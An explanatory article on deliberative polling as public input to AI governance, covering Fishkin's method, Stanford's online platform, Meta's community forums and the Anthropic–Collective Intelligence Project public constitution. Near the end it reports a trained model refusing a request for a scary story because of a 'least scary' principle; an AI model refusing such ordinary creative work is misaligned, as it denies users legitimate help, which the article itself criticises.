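# Deliberative polling as public input to AI governance

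## How a deliberative poll works and how it differs from an opinion poll

In a deliberative poll, people answer the same questions before and after learning about an issue and discussing it. The organisers recruit a representative sample of a population and survey its members. They then give them balanced information, time to discuss the issue in small groups and a chance to question experts, and survey them again. James Fishkin, an American political scientist, devised the method in the late 1980s. Since 2023 his Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University has used it to survey people about AI, mostly with Meta and other technology companies.

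### What a snap poll measures

An ordinary opinion survey, or snap poll, measures how people answer a stranger's question without preparation. In October 2026, AP-NORC reported in "Most adults think AI is developing too fast" that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% said AI was developing too slowly. That is a real fact about American opinion, but it doesn't show what respondents had in mind. Some of the 64% may have been thinking of jobs, others of chatbots for children, and some may never have considered the pace of AI until asked. The figure also doesn't show how many would keep their view after hearing about the possible downsides of a slower pace, or who would have to enforce it.

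The standard explanation of why people come to such questions unprepared is rational ignorance, an idea from the economist Anthony Downs. Learning about a policy takes hours, and one person's vote or survey answer almost never changes the outcome, so most people sensibly spend the time on something else.

Many poll respondents answer questions on which they have no settled opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse called such answers "non-attitudes." In the best-known demonstration, in the late 1970s, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people whether Congress should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist. About a third of respondents took a side when interviewers did not explicitly offer a "no opinion" option. Questions about AI policy seem likely to draw such answers too, since many are technical and new.

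*Justification of principles for healthcare priority setting*, an article on how health systems might use public values, lists three faults in ordinary polling that Fishkin wanted to fix. Respondents may lack information, they may not see how one of their judgements bears on another, and they may have no motive to form a judgement. To illustrate the second fault, the article notes that money spent on one treatment cannot pay for another. Similarly, someone polled about AI might want a chatbot to remember everything and the company that makes it to store nothing, without seeing that the two conflict.

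Fishkin aims to estimate what the public *would* think if people could consider an issue under good conditions. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) stresses that the result is a hypothetical public will, not the actual one. Critics doubt that a mini-public (a small group chosen to mirror a population and asked to deliberate) can speak for people who did not deliberate. The same paper raises the more practical limit that participants can rate only the proposals somebody else has put on the questionnaire. Snap polls have the same limit, and deliberation does not remove it.

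Deliberative polling spread well before anyone applied it to AI. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) reports that Fishkin's Stanford lab, formerly the Center for Deliberative Democracy, organised more than 50 in-person deliberations between 1990 and 2017, including a poll on energy policy in Texas and a consultation on constitutional change in Mongolia. The lab is a university research group that directs the design of polls and analyses the results, and it often leaves recruitment to a commercial polling firm.

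### The steps of a deliberative poll

The organisers first recruit a sample, typically 200 to 300 people for a poll held in person, ideally by random invitation. For a Finnish poll in 2023, the organisers invited 30,000 randomly chosen people, selected 671 by quota, and paid each of them €200 for a weekend (Jäske, 2024). The payment is meant to attract people who would not otherwise give up a weekend for politics. Where they can, organisers also recruit a control group in the same way. Its members answer both surveys but do not deliberate.

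Participants fill in the first survey before the event. They give their views on specific proposals, often as a rating from 0 to 10, and usually answer questions that test their knowledge. They then receive a briefing, vetted by outsiders, that sets out each proposal with arguments for and against. At the forum on generative AI that Meta commissioned in October 2023, an advisory committee vetted the material for 38 proposals and supplied many of the experts who later answered questions, according to *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024). Such a committee has a lot of influence because its members decide what counts as a fair statement of each side.

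Discussion alternates between small groups and plenary sessions. A moderator keeps order in each small group but otherwise stays out of the discussion. The Stanford lab's guidelines tell moderators not to give opinions, take a show of hands, bring in outside information or correct false statements. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another, and the panel answers them at the plenary sessions.

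Participants then take the second survey, each answering alone. They are not asked to reach a consensus or write a recommendation, because a group that must agree can end up with the view of its most confident member. The survey produces a distribution of considered opinions, meaning the views participants hold at the end, whether or not they changed. Chang and colleagues emphasize that unchanged views are also findings, because participants still hold them after a weekend of counter-arguments.

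Views often do change, though. *DeliberationBench* (2026), a paper that uses deliberative polls to measure the influence of chatbots, summarises earlier research as showing frequent and substantial shifts in average opinion and measurable gains in knowledge. Deliberation can also bring political opponents closer together, mainly on complex policy questions and less on symbolic ones tied to people's identities.

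### The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform

Flying hundreds of people to a hotel and training moderators for them is expensive. Since 2018, Stanford researchers have run deliberations on their own video platform, which doesn't use human moderators. By the end of 2025, more than 30,000 people had used it. Gelauff and colleagues, who built it, describe in detail how it works.

As participants arrive, the software randomly assigns them to rooms of, ideally, 8 to 15 people. Microphones are off by default. A participant who wants to talk clicks a button and gets 45 seconds, or joins a queue that everyone can see. Anyone may interrupt for 15 seconds, which in practice people do to report a sound problem or ask for a quick clarification. If the room is silent for 20 seconds, the software prompts everyone to speak. It also privately prompts anyone who has said nothing for about three minutes,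 and some of these prompts contain the briefing argument the group has discussed least.

The group controls the pace, within limits. Any participant can call a vote on moving to the next topic, and the room moves on if more than half of those who respond agree, with a minimum of two votes in favour. The software reminds the group of this option as the allotted time runs out and forces the move once a topic has run 20% over. (The last topic gets no such grace.)

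Participants usually spend the final 15 minutes on questions for the experts. Each participant submits one, and everyone ranks the list. The software combines the rankings with a Borda count, in which a question earns more points the higher each person places it. The group then edits the questions, starting with the highest-ranked, and ranks them again to select two. Organisers can use an AI tool to pool the questions from all the rooms into a short list within minutes.

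The platform does no fact-checking, following the same rule as human moderators. The vetted arguments stay on screen, and a participant who doubts a claim can challenge it or turn it into a question for the panel. If nobody does, a false statement can remain uncorrected when participants take the second survey. The designers accept some error so that the organisers cannot tilt the discussion. To catch abuse, software scores the live transcript for toxic language and alerts human supervisors, who can mute or remove a participant.

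The best evidence on whether an automated platform works as well as a human moderator comes from the Finnish poll. In *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues describe how the organisers randomly assigned the 671 participants to face-to-face groups with human moderators, Zoom groups with human moderators, or Stanford's automated platform. Everything else stayed the same. The participants discussed four citizens' initiatives, which called for a trial of drug consumption rooms, the legalisation of cannabis, a lower fuel tax and the abolition of a tax on diesel vehicles.

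In all three settings, support for the two drug initiatives rose and support for the two tax cuts fell, Lovio reports in *671 Finns took part in the Citizens’ Parliament*, and the automated version cost considerably less. Gelauff and colleagues describe the shifts as similar in size. With more than 200 people in each setting, a trial like this would detect a large difference between software and human moderators but could miss a small one.

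A second randomised trial, on agricultural policy, took place in Nepal in May 2025. In it, 268 people joined the platform for a single 90-minute, audio-only session with a different closing phase. Gelauff and colleagues report that the Finnish findings mostly held, despite greater technical difficulties. Researchers connected with the platform took part in both studies, but random allocation is about as good a safeguard against bias as the field has, and the findings largely held across two quite different countries.

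The builders of the online version acknowledge its drawbacks. Participants miss the shared meals and coffee breaks where strangers warm to one another, they drop out more easily, and some lack a quiet room or confidence with computers. But its low cost makes much larger events possible. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* argues for including the wider public in deliberations of the same design, because merely hearing about other people's deliberation may have little effect on polarised issues.

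### Separating the effect of deliberation from other changes

Suppose opinion among participants shifts between the two surveys. The deliberation may have caused that, but so may a news story, or the mere experience of answering the first survey and then thinking about it. The control group is there to catch such influences. Analysts take the change among participants and subtract the change among controls, which gives the difference in differences:

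effect = (P₂ − P₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

P₁ and P₂ are the participants' average ratings before and after the event, and C₁ and C₂ are the control group's average ratings at the same two times.

Two ratings from Meta's 2023 forum, both on a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 10 (strong support), show why the subtraction is worth doing. Brazilians rated the proposal that chatbots should use a person's past conversations to improve the service even if that person is not informed. Germans rated the proposal that chatbots should be as humanlike as possible even if the user is not informed.

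| Proposal | Participants | Change | Controls | Change | Difference in differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil: use past conversations, user not informed | 5.08 to 4.02 | −1.06 | 5.75 to 5.85 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| Germany: humanlike chatbots, user not informed | 2.76 to 2.07 | −0.69 | 3.53 to 3.02 | −0.50 | −0.19 |

In Brazil the controls hardly changed (the 0.01 discrepancy in the table is due to rounding). Subtracting their small rise from the participants' fall gives −1.06 − 0.09 = −1.15, which is highly significant and the forum's largest effect there. Chang and colleagues attribute this kind of shift to the forum.

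In Germany, by contrast, the effect of deliberation was too small to distinguish from chance. Participants' support for undisclosed humanlike chatbots fell by 0.69 that autumn, which is highly significant by itself, but support also fell by 0.50 in the control group, which did not deliberate. The difference is −0.69 + 0.50 = −0.19, so the forum may have had little to do with the shift in opinion. A report with no control group would have presented the whole fall as a result of deliberation.

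The formula removes any fixed gap between the two groups, but it is valid only if both groups' views would have changed by the same amount without the event. On both of these proposals, the participants were already significantly more opposed than the controls before deliberating. They had also selected themselves to some degree, since only 32% of the Brazilians invited to the forum took part, whereas 77% of the Brazilian controls completed the second survey. People willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may have been about to change their views anyway. This would be hard to rule out from the forum's data alone.

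### The Norwegian experiment

One remedy is to have the control group deliberate too, but about a different topic. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) reports a Norwegian study that did this. The researchers recruited 207 people from a random sample of 24,001 in the national population registry, and held two events, in June and September 2022. One group of 118 discussed the use of AI by public authorities. The other 89 discussed carbon capture and storage, and served as the control group for the questions about AI. Both groups read briefings, attended a five-hour event on the Stanford platform, put questions to experts, and answered the same survey before and after. The Research Council of Norway funded the work, according to *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?* (2025), the page of fAIrgov, the research project behind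 the study.

The AI group considered three decisions that Norwegian officials make by hand: where to settle refugees, which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work, and whom to release on parole. Arnesen explains in *Enhancing public sector AI* that an algorithm might help with the sick leave decision by predicting how long someone's leave will last. Some other countries already use models that predict reoffending when deciding on parole, and these models are controversial.

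Support for AI rose in all three cases. The supplement to the article, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), gives the averages on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral:

| Use of AI | AI group | Carbon group |
|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.28 to 5.22 | 4.19 to 4.26 |
| Sick-leave meetings | 4.32 to 5.17 | 4.00 to 4.06 |
| Parole | 3.58 to 4.49 | 3.49 to 3.42 |

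The estimated effects range from roughly 0.85 to 1.0 points, and all are statistically significant. On parole, the average moved from mild opposition to mild support. Participants in the AI group also rated their own knowledge of AI about 0.4 points higher than before on a five-point scale, while the carbon group's ratings did not change.

The Norwegian study gives stronger evidence about cause than the comparison in Meta's forum, because everyone in it had accepted an invitation, turned up and sat through five hours of structured discussion. Only one group changed its mind about AI, so the cause was something in the content of the AI sessions, not a general willingness to take part or the pleasant experience of being consulted.

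It is less certain how far the result extends to Norwegians in general. fAIrgov describes the people who joined its polls as fairly representative, although most of those invited declined. The registry data support this for gender and income but not for education, where 61% of participants had a higher education, compared with 37% of everyone drawn. Voters were also over-represented, and people over 70 were under-represented. The researchers found essentially the same effects after reweighting the results by age, gender and county, but this did not correct for the surplus of graduates.

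It is also unclear which part of the day changed people's minds, because the briefing, the discussion and the experts were all part of the same treatment. Arnesen and colleagues connect the rise in support to the rise in knowledge. That is plausible, but the two rose together in the same people, and the experiment did not vary them separately. A third group that only read the briefing would have helped show how much the talking added.

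## What the polls run with Meta and other companies found

Between October 2023 and November 2025, Fishkin's lab ran four deliberative polls on AI with Meta, one of which also involved five other companies. Meta calls its own polls Community Forums. The largest took place online on 28 and 29 October 2023. Participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered what principles should guide chatbots when they deal with users.

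### Who took part in the 2023 forum

The participants came from the panels of YouGov, a polling company whose panellists sign up to answer surveys. YouGov interviewed about 16,300 people in the four countries and asked whether they would like to join a series of online discussions. Of the 5,476 who were interested, 3,974 received an invitation and the other 1,502 served as controls. 1,545 people took part in the discussions and completed both surveys, and 1,108 controls also completed both surveys. The organisers had hoped for 200 participants per country and got between 336 and 414.

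Chang and colleagues overstate their case when they call the participants "highly representative" and conclude that the results generalise to each country's population. Only 9.4% of the people YouGov interviewed took part, and the panels leave out everyone who never signed up. YouGov weighted the results by age, gender and education, which corrects for a surplus of graduates, for example, but not for a probable surplus of people curious about AI. Among the American participants, 59.5% had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot before the event, whereas the Pew Research Center found in July 2023 that 18% of US adults had used ChatGPT. The forum's question was broader and came three months later, but those differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

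The gap in completion rates seen in Brazil held across the four countries, where about 39% of invitees took part and completed the second survey, compared with 74% of controls. Chang and colleagues checked whether the remaining participants resembled the remaining controls by comparing how the two groups had rated 36 proposals before the event. The groups differed significantly on three proposals in Brazil, two in Spain and one in the United States, about as many as chance would produce, but they differed on 13 in Germany.

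This check is reassuring for three of the countries, but it shows only that participants resembled controls. Everyone in both groups had told YouGov that they wanted to discuss AI, so the comparison does not cover the roughly 10,900 people who had not.

Over the weekend, participants spent an average of about two hours each deliberating in small groups, out of 3.8 hours scheduled. Gelauff and colleagues list 1,602 people whom the platform assigned to at least one small-group room, slightly more than the number who completed both surveys. Together, these people spent 3,243 hours in the rooms. With about ten people in a room at a time, an equal share of the talking would be roughly 12 minutes per person. These figures don't include the sessions with experts.

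### What participants wanted from chatbots

The table gives the percentage of participants who supported each proposal before and after deliberating.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations, user not informed | 41.6 to 30.2 | 33.7 to 24.7 | 44.9 to 37.9 | 43.7 to 34.0 |
| Use past conversations, user informed and able to delete them | 77.4 to 83.4 | 78.2 to 81.4 | 74.6 to 87.8 | 67.3 to 78.0 |
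| Make chatbots humanlike | 47.5 to 48.2 | 41.9 to 39.6 | 37.7 to 53.7 | 39.4 to 43.4 |
| Make chatbots as humanlike as possible, user informed | 52.7 to 63.4 | 53.3 to 57.9 | 45.9 to 61.5 | 47.1 to 51.7 |
| Limit chatbots to friendly companionship | 72.5 to 78.2 | 77.7 to 77.8 | 69.5 to 76.6 | 67.6 to 72.8 |
| Make chatbots inoffensive by default | 66.0 to 73.3 | 60.9 to 65.5 | 68.4 to 66.0 | 62.8 to 67.1 |
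| Let assistants say things some people find offensive | 45.0 to 37.3 | 33.0 to 33.3 | 38.4 to 40.7 | 42.3 to 38.3 |

Some of the increases are smaller than they look, because fewer people answered "don't know" the second time. For example, American support for the companionship limit rose by 5.2 percentage points, but the average rating on the 0 to 10 scale rose only from 7.50 to 7.55.

Participants wanted to know what a chatbot does with their conversations and to have some control over it. They also considered how often a chatbot should tell users that it is a bot, a more revealing question because constant reminders are annoying. Support for a reminder with every reply fell from 33.6% to 19% in the United States and from 21.6% to 6% in Spain. The most popular option was a single notice when the user registers, though it did not reach a majority in any country, and hardly anyone wanted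 no notice.

Spain was the only country where opinion on humanlike design changed much. Chang and colleagues write that 16% of the Spanish participants changed their minds, but the figure is a net rise in support of 16 percentage points, so more people may have changed their minds, some in each direction. Part of the rise coincided with a fall in "don't know" answers, from 6.6% to 0.9%. Opinion in the other three countries stayed divided. In all four, large majorities opposed making chatbots as humanlike as possible without informing the user.

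More than 70% of participants in every country wanted to limit chatbots to friendly companionship and rule out romance. In Brazil, 78.2% supported this limit, but 63.7% also agreed that users should be free to interact with chatbots in any way they like within the law, so at least 41.9% must have supported both. One of Fishkin's criticisms of ordinary polls is that respondents don't notice when their answers are in tension, and this evidently still happened after a weekend of deliberation.

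Participants mostly wanted chatbots to be inoffensive unless the user chooses otherwise. When the proposal specified that users would be informed, support for potentially offensive answers was close to 50% in Brazil, Spain and the United States, and 41.9% in Germany. Around 60% of German men and around 35% of German women favoured this group of proposals, and deliberation barely narrowed the gap.

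Participants answered five factual questions before and after the event, and the briefing contained all the answers. They improved most on the meaning of "hallucination", which is when a chatbot presents false information as fact. The share who answered correctly rose from 39.5% to 60.0% in Germany and from 34.0% to 49.6% in the United States, but only from 25.3% to 32.7% in Brazil. Other questions remained hard. After the event, only 24.4% of American participants could identify the kind of data used to train a language model, so opinions about chatbots can still be quite uninformed after deliberation.

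### How much of the change came from deliberation

American participants' average ratings changed significantly on 16 of the 36 proposals with control figures. Subtracting the change among controls leaves only four significant differences.

Of the 144 such comparisons across all four countries, 30 are significant at the 5% level: 11 in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. If deliberation had no effect, about seven would be significant by chance. The forum therefore changed opinions, but some of the 30 results are probably flukes, and the 5% test can't show which. Ten of them also pass a stricter 1% test, which one or two would pass by chance.

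The American results are weak in this respect. Chance alone would produce about two significant results in 36 comparisons, and four or more roughly one time in ten if the comparisons were independent. They are not quite independent because they all use the same people, which makes clusters of false positives more likely. But subtracting one noisy change from another also makes small effects hard to detect. No effect smaller than 0.4 points on the 0 to 10 scale reached significance in any country, so the forum may have had many modest effects that the test missed.

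Agreement between countries is better evidence than any single asterisk, because YouGov recruited the four samples separately. Two proposals stand out:

| Effect of deliberation, in points on the 0 to 10 scale | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations, user not informed | −1.15 | −0.46 (not significant) | −0.49 | −0.60 |
| Use past conversations, user informed and able to delete them | +0.57 | +0.33 (not significant) | +0.99 | +0.51 |

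The forum's most trustworthy finding about change is that deliberation made people less willing to let chatbots use their conversations secretly and more willing to allow it with notice and a delete button. The Spanish shift on humanlike chatbots also has some support. The general question has no control figure, but on the version where the user is informed, ratings rose by 0.90 among Spanish participants and by 0.20 among the controls.

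The German results need more caution because the two groups started so far apart. The largest effect, 1.01 points, was on the proposal that chatbots should rely mainly on sources from the user's own country. Participants' ratings rose by 0.48, from 5.32 to 5.80, while the controls' fell by 0.53, from 6.02 to 5.49. More than half of the measured effect therefore comes from the change among the controls, who did not deliberate. Their fall may reflect a real trend that the forum reversed, or the two groups may have drifted back towards each other.

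The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States, from 56.4% to 61.0% in Germany, from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain and from 77.6% to 81.7% in Brazil. In Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*, the lab's associate director, Alice Siu, says the shift "underscores the value of informed discussion in shaping public opinion." The published comparison with controls omits this question, so readers cannot tell from it whether discussion caused the shift.

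Participants may also have warmed to AI because they tried chatbots between the surveys and found them useful, rather than because of the discussions. The share of American participants who had ever used a chatbot rose from 59.5% to 71.3% between the surveys. Opinion could also become friendlier without a forum. American controls raised their rating of humanlike chatbots, in the version where the user is informed, by 0.40 points, while participants raised theirs by only 0.10.

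Unchanged ratings are also findings. American participants' average rating of the companionship limit was about 7.5 both before and after they heard the counter-arguments, though individuals may have moved in opposite directions and cancelled each other out. The control group helps show what caused a change, but it is little help in judging whether the participants represent anyone else. More than 70% of the participants wanted the limit. It is less certain that more than 70% of Americans would want it after deliberating, because the people who volunteered may differ from those who didn't.

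### The 2024 forum on AI agents

When Meta released the 2023 results, Broxmeyer (2024), in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, announced a similar forum in several more countries. It took place in October 2024 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Meta reports a sample of 887 people, and Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) adds that 1,033 controls answered both surveys. The subject was AI agents, which carry out tasks for users as well as answering questions. Participants considered how proactive and personalised agents should be, and how agents and users should interact.

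In response to the 19 proposals, participants wanted to actively choose what an agent remembers about them and were less comfortable with agents that complete tasks without telling the user, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports that they also liked agents that respond to emotional cues, and preferred agents tailored to their culture or region over standardised ones. In the 2023 forum, majorities in all four countries also accepted the use of emotional cues if the user is informed.

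Participants again tried the technology and came to like it more. In Turkey, the share who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84%. The share who saw AI as having a positive impact on their lives rose by 8 to 12 points in four of the countries, reaching 88.7% in Nigeria. In South Africa, it rose by only 1.1 points, to 63.8%.

### The two forums of November 2025

In November 2025 the lab ran a forum on AI agents with Meta, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. It asked 503 people in the United States and India how they would want to use agents and where they saw the most value. Participants favoured agents for repetitive, low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. They were more open to risky uses if the agent had to get approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum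 on AI Agents* adds that people wanted agents to ask about their cultural preferences rather than infer them from location or language.

Neither summary gives percentages for these findings, so "favoured" could mean 55% or 85%. The lab invites readers to contact Siu for a full briefing. According to the platform's records, the average participant spent about 1.7 hours in the small groups. Siu has announced another industry-wide forum for 2026, with more companies and a broader agenda.

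Meta's other forum that month was about AI wearables, mainly glasses that can record and interpret what the wearer sees. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables* gives the sample as 550 people, 300 in the United States and 250 in India, while the detailed reports give 319 and 261. The central question was who should control what the glasses record. American support for letting the wearer decide rose from 72.5% to 85.5%, and Indian support stayed at 81%. The two countries differed more on glasses that record automatically when the AI determines it would be useful. Indian support for these fell from 52.5% to 39.4%, while American support was already low and opposition grew from 54.7% to 72.7%.

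After deliberating, 74.1% of Indian participants wanted governments to decide how people may use the glasses in public, compared with 38.9% of Americans. But 71.4% of the Indians also wanted people to decide for themselves, so at least 45% endorsed both. Some of them may have tended to agree with any proposal in the survey.

The Indian sample was also far from representative of the country. Only 17.6% of participants lived in rural areas, where most Indians live, and about 45% were graduates. Both wearables reports compare participants with controls before the event but give no control figures for afterwards, so deliberation may not have caused all of the changes.

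A software fault affected both November forums. Gelauff and colleagues disclose that from February 2025 to February 2026 the platform failed to display its private prompts to quiet participants, although it logged them as shown. The wearables reports still describe the platform as nudging people to speak. Because the prompts weren't displayed, they can't explain why 50.9% in India agreed that the platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions, compared with 20% in the United States. A general tendency to agree might explain part of that gap.

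In 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab asked the American wearables group about the impact of AI on their lives, as it had asked a separate American sample in 2023. The share of the wearables group who saw a positive impact rose from 38.2% before deliberation to 47.2% after. The 2023 group had also become more positive after deliberating, but it started with a higher share than the 2025 group finished with.

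The platform's records list this forum's topic as "Frontier AI; AI wearables", but neither of the two reports contains a table of opinions on frontier AI (the most advanced models). Frontier AI appears mainly in a knowledge question. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that the share of participants who could pick out an accurate description of it rose from 51.2% to 78.7% in the United States and from 57.0% to 74.7% in India. A breakdown of American answers by place of residence also includes a few questions about sharing personal data for AI research, but gives no overall results for them.

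## How alignment assemblies differ from deliberative polls

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology, introduced alignment assemblies in 2023. The group's *We should all get to decide what to do about AI* explains that "alignment" refers to bringing technology into line with collective values, and "assembly" to bringing ordinary people together for a conversation about AI that they guide. The group also wants someone with power over AI to be listening. Its co-founder Divya Siddarth says in Democracy Technologies' *Can alignment assemblies bring democracy to Silicon Valley* that the group started with AI companies because they were already making the consequential decisions.

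The term "alignment assembly" describes a purpose and covers several methods. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* describes a pilot with OpenAI that ranked the risks that most concerned the US public. It used a wiki-survey, in which participants can add statements for one another to vote on. Taiwan's digital ministry adapted its own consultation process, vTaiwan, and Creative Commons held an assembly on the use of openly licensed work in AI training. Meta's forums would nearly qualify, but the organisers set the agenda. Because the methods vary, a useful comparison needs a particular assembly, and the best documented is the one the project ran with Anthropic in 2023.

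### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles for how a model should respond. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had members of the public write an alternative constitution.

The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 US adults, balanced by age, gender, income and geography. The researchers admitted only people who said they had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter produced a lot of spam. They argue that the filter did little harm to the sample, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But hearing of ChatGPT takes much less interest than reading about generative AI and discussing it, so the sample probably leaned towards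 people interested in AI.

Participants used Polis, an online tool that shows people short statements and lets them agree, disagree or pass. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. After casting at least 30 votes, a participant could add statements for others to vote on. Participants submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and irrelevant statements, which left 275. They also removed "The AI should report illegal activity", because a constitution could not give the model that ability.

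The participants cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each, so the average participant voted on at most a seventh of the 275 statements. (The paper gives an average of 34, but that is the number of votes per submitted statement.)

Polis treats the votes as a large table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It reduces the table to two dimensions, so that people who voted alike sit close together on a map, and then divides the map into clusters. Here it found two groups, of 708 and 386 people, which add up to more than the 1,002 participants reported. Each statement then gets a score for "group-aware consensus", which multiplies the estimated shares of the groups that agree with it:

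consensus = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If everyone in the larger group agrees but half of the smaller group does not, the score is 0.5, even though about 82% of all participants agree. The formula is meant to prevent a majority from outvoting a minority.

The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, which put the cut-off at 0.723. They chose 95 to match the number in Anthropic's constitution, so that the two constitutions would be comparable. A different cut-off would have produced a different constitution. Statements received at most about 139 votes each on average, roughly 50 of them from the smaller group, so a statement near the cut-off could easily have landed on the other side by chance.

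The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The resulting public constitution has 75 principles. It shares roughly half of its concepts with Anthropic's constitution but puts more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

### What tests of the model found

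Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. During training, each model produced pairs of responses, and the principles in its constitution determined which response in each pair it learned to prefer.

The two performed almost identically on general knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the standard one) and on school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability, age and race. Human raters found the two about equally helpful. On harmlessness the standard model came out 22 points ahead on the Elo scale, which chess players also use. That means raters would prefer it about 53% of the time, a gap only just large enough to be statistically significant. (The paper's table labels this row "harmfulness", which would reverse the result, but the text treats a higher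 score as better.)

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that none of these tests measured whether the model follows the public's principles. Their examples suggest that it does, sometimes too literally. One principle is "Choose the response that is least scary." When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the public model declined, while the standard model began one about a girl alone at home. The people who voted for a less scary AI probably didn't want it to refuse requests for scary stories. The assembly had no small groups, where someone might have raised this point.

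### The two designs part by part

| | Meta's 2023 forum | Collective Constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the options | Organisers, who fixed 38 proposals | Mostly participants, after 21 statements from the researchers |
| Briefing | Vetted arguments for and against each proposal, plus expert panels | Instructions and a list of frequently asked questions |
| Discussion | About two hours in small groups | None |
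| Sample | 1,545 people in four countries who volunteered for a weekend | 1,002 Americans already familiar with generative AI |
| Control group | 1,108 people | None |
| Result | Percentages and average ratings for each proposal, before and after | Statements ranked by agreement across groups |

In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) describe an ordinary poll as collecting instinctive opinions on constrained options, and a deliberative poll as collecting reflective opinions on constrained options. They list Polis under "reflective opinions on open-ended questions", though they also call its process "minimally reflective".

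The Anthropic assembly was open-ended, but calling it "reflective" is too generous. By Revel and Pénigaud's own standard, reflection means weighing one's aspirations against conflicting values until one reaches a considered judgement. The assembly was closer to a snap poll in which the respondents write the questions. Participants read one-sentence statements and clicked a button to vote on them. They saw other people's ideas, which a snap poll doesn't offer, but nobody gave them arguments for or against those ideas or asked them to reconsider a vote. There was also no second survey to check whether anyone had changed their mind. Huang and colleagues concede that deliberation could have produced "a more reflective public voice."

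The scoring formula also favours statements that are hard to oppose, and the public constitution includes principles such as choosing the response with "the most good qualities." The researchers found little polarisation and took this as a sign of common ground, but participants disagreed when a statement forced a choice. They voted on one statement that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither made it into the constitution, so the developers still have to decide what the model does when the two conflict.

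### Should a chatbot act as a romantic partner?

Participants in Meta's forum answered several versions of this question. Large majorities wanted to limit chatbots to friendly companionship. Chang and colleagues report that, after deliberation, about 37% of participants in each of the four countries supported letting informed users treat chatbots however they like, including as romantic partners. Opposition ranged from 42.6% in the United States to 50.5% in Germany. German support had risen from 25.7% to 37.2% while opposition stayed at about 50%, so the gain came mainly from people who had been undecided or in the middle. American men remained about 20 percentage points more favourable than American women.

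A company could learn a lot from those figures, but only about the proposals on the questionnaire. A participant could say in their small group that romantic chatbots should be for adults only, or that a company should not be able to raise the price of a chatbot partner someone has grown attached to, but the final survey would have no place to record either view.

In Polis, anyone could write those statements, and thousands of votes might show that one of them was popular. But the constitution would probably contain no rule on the basic question of whether chatbots may offer romance, which would leave the developer free to decide. If 78% of each of two groups agreed that chatbots should stick to friendship, that statement's score would be 0.78 × 0.78 = 0.61, below the cut-off in the Anthropic assembly. A statement allowing romance would score far lower.

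Anthropic's own constitution has a rule that the model should prefer the response "least intended to build a relationship with the user." The public constitution has no such rule. Its nearest equivalents concern respecting personal boundaries and not leading people on. A reader can't tell from the public constitution alone whether participants rejected a rule about relationships or never proposed one, though the researchers have published the votes. In a deliberative poll, every participant is asked every question, so a lack of support is visible.

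A deliberative poll is therefore the better design when the options are known and involve a trade-off, particularly for learning how opinion divides or what deliberation changed. Polis is better for finding out which options to consider. It also demands much less of participants, who don't have to give up a weekend. It would make sense to use Polis or a similar tool first, and then put the most important disagreements to a deliberative poll.

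### Global Dialogues and the 2025 industry forum

The project has since moved towards more reflection. Its main programme, Global Dialogues, launched in February 2025 and uses a text-based platform called Remesh. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes the general method, in which participants first learn about an issue, then answer open questions in their own words, rate one another's answers and consider the most representative ones. Nobody can rate thousands of answers, so software predicts the missing ratings. Some of the agreement in the results is therefore predicted, and Revel and Pénigaud give the reported accuracy of predictions about individuals as 75 to 80%.

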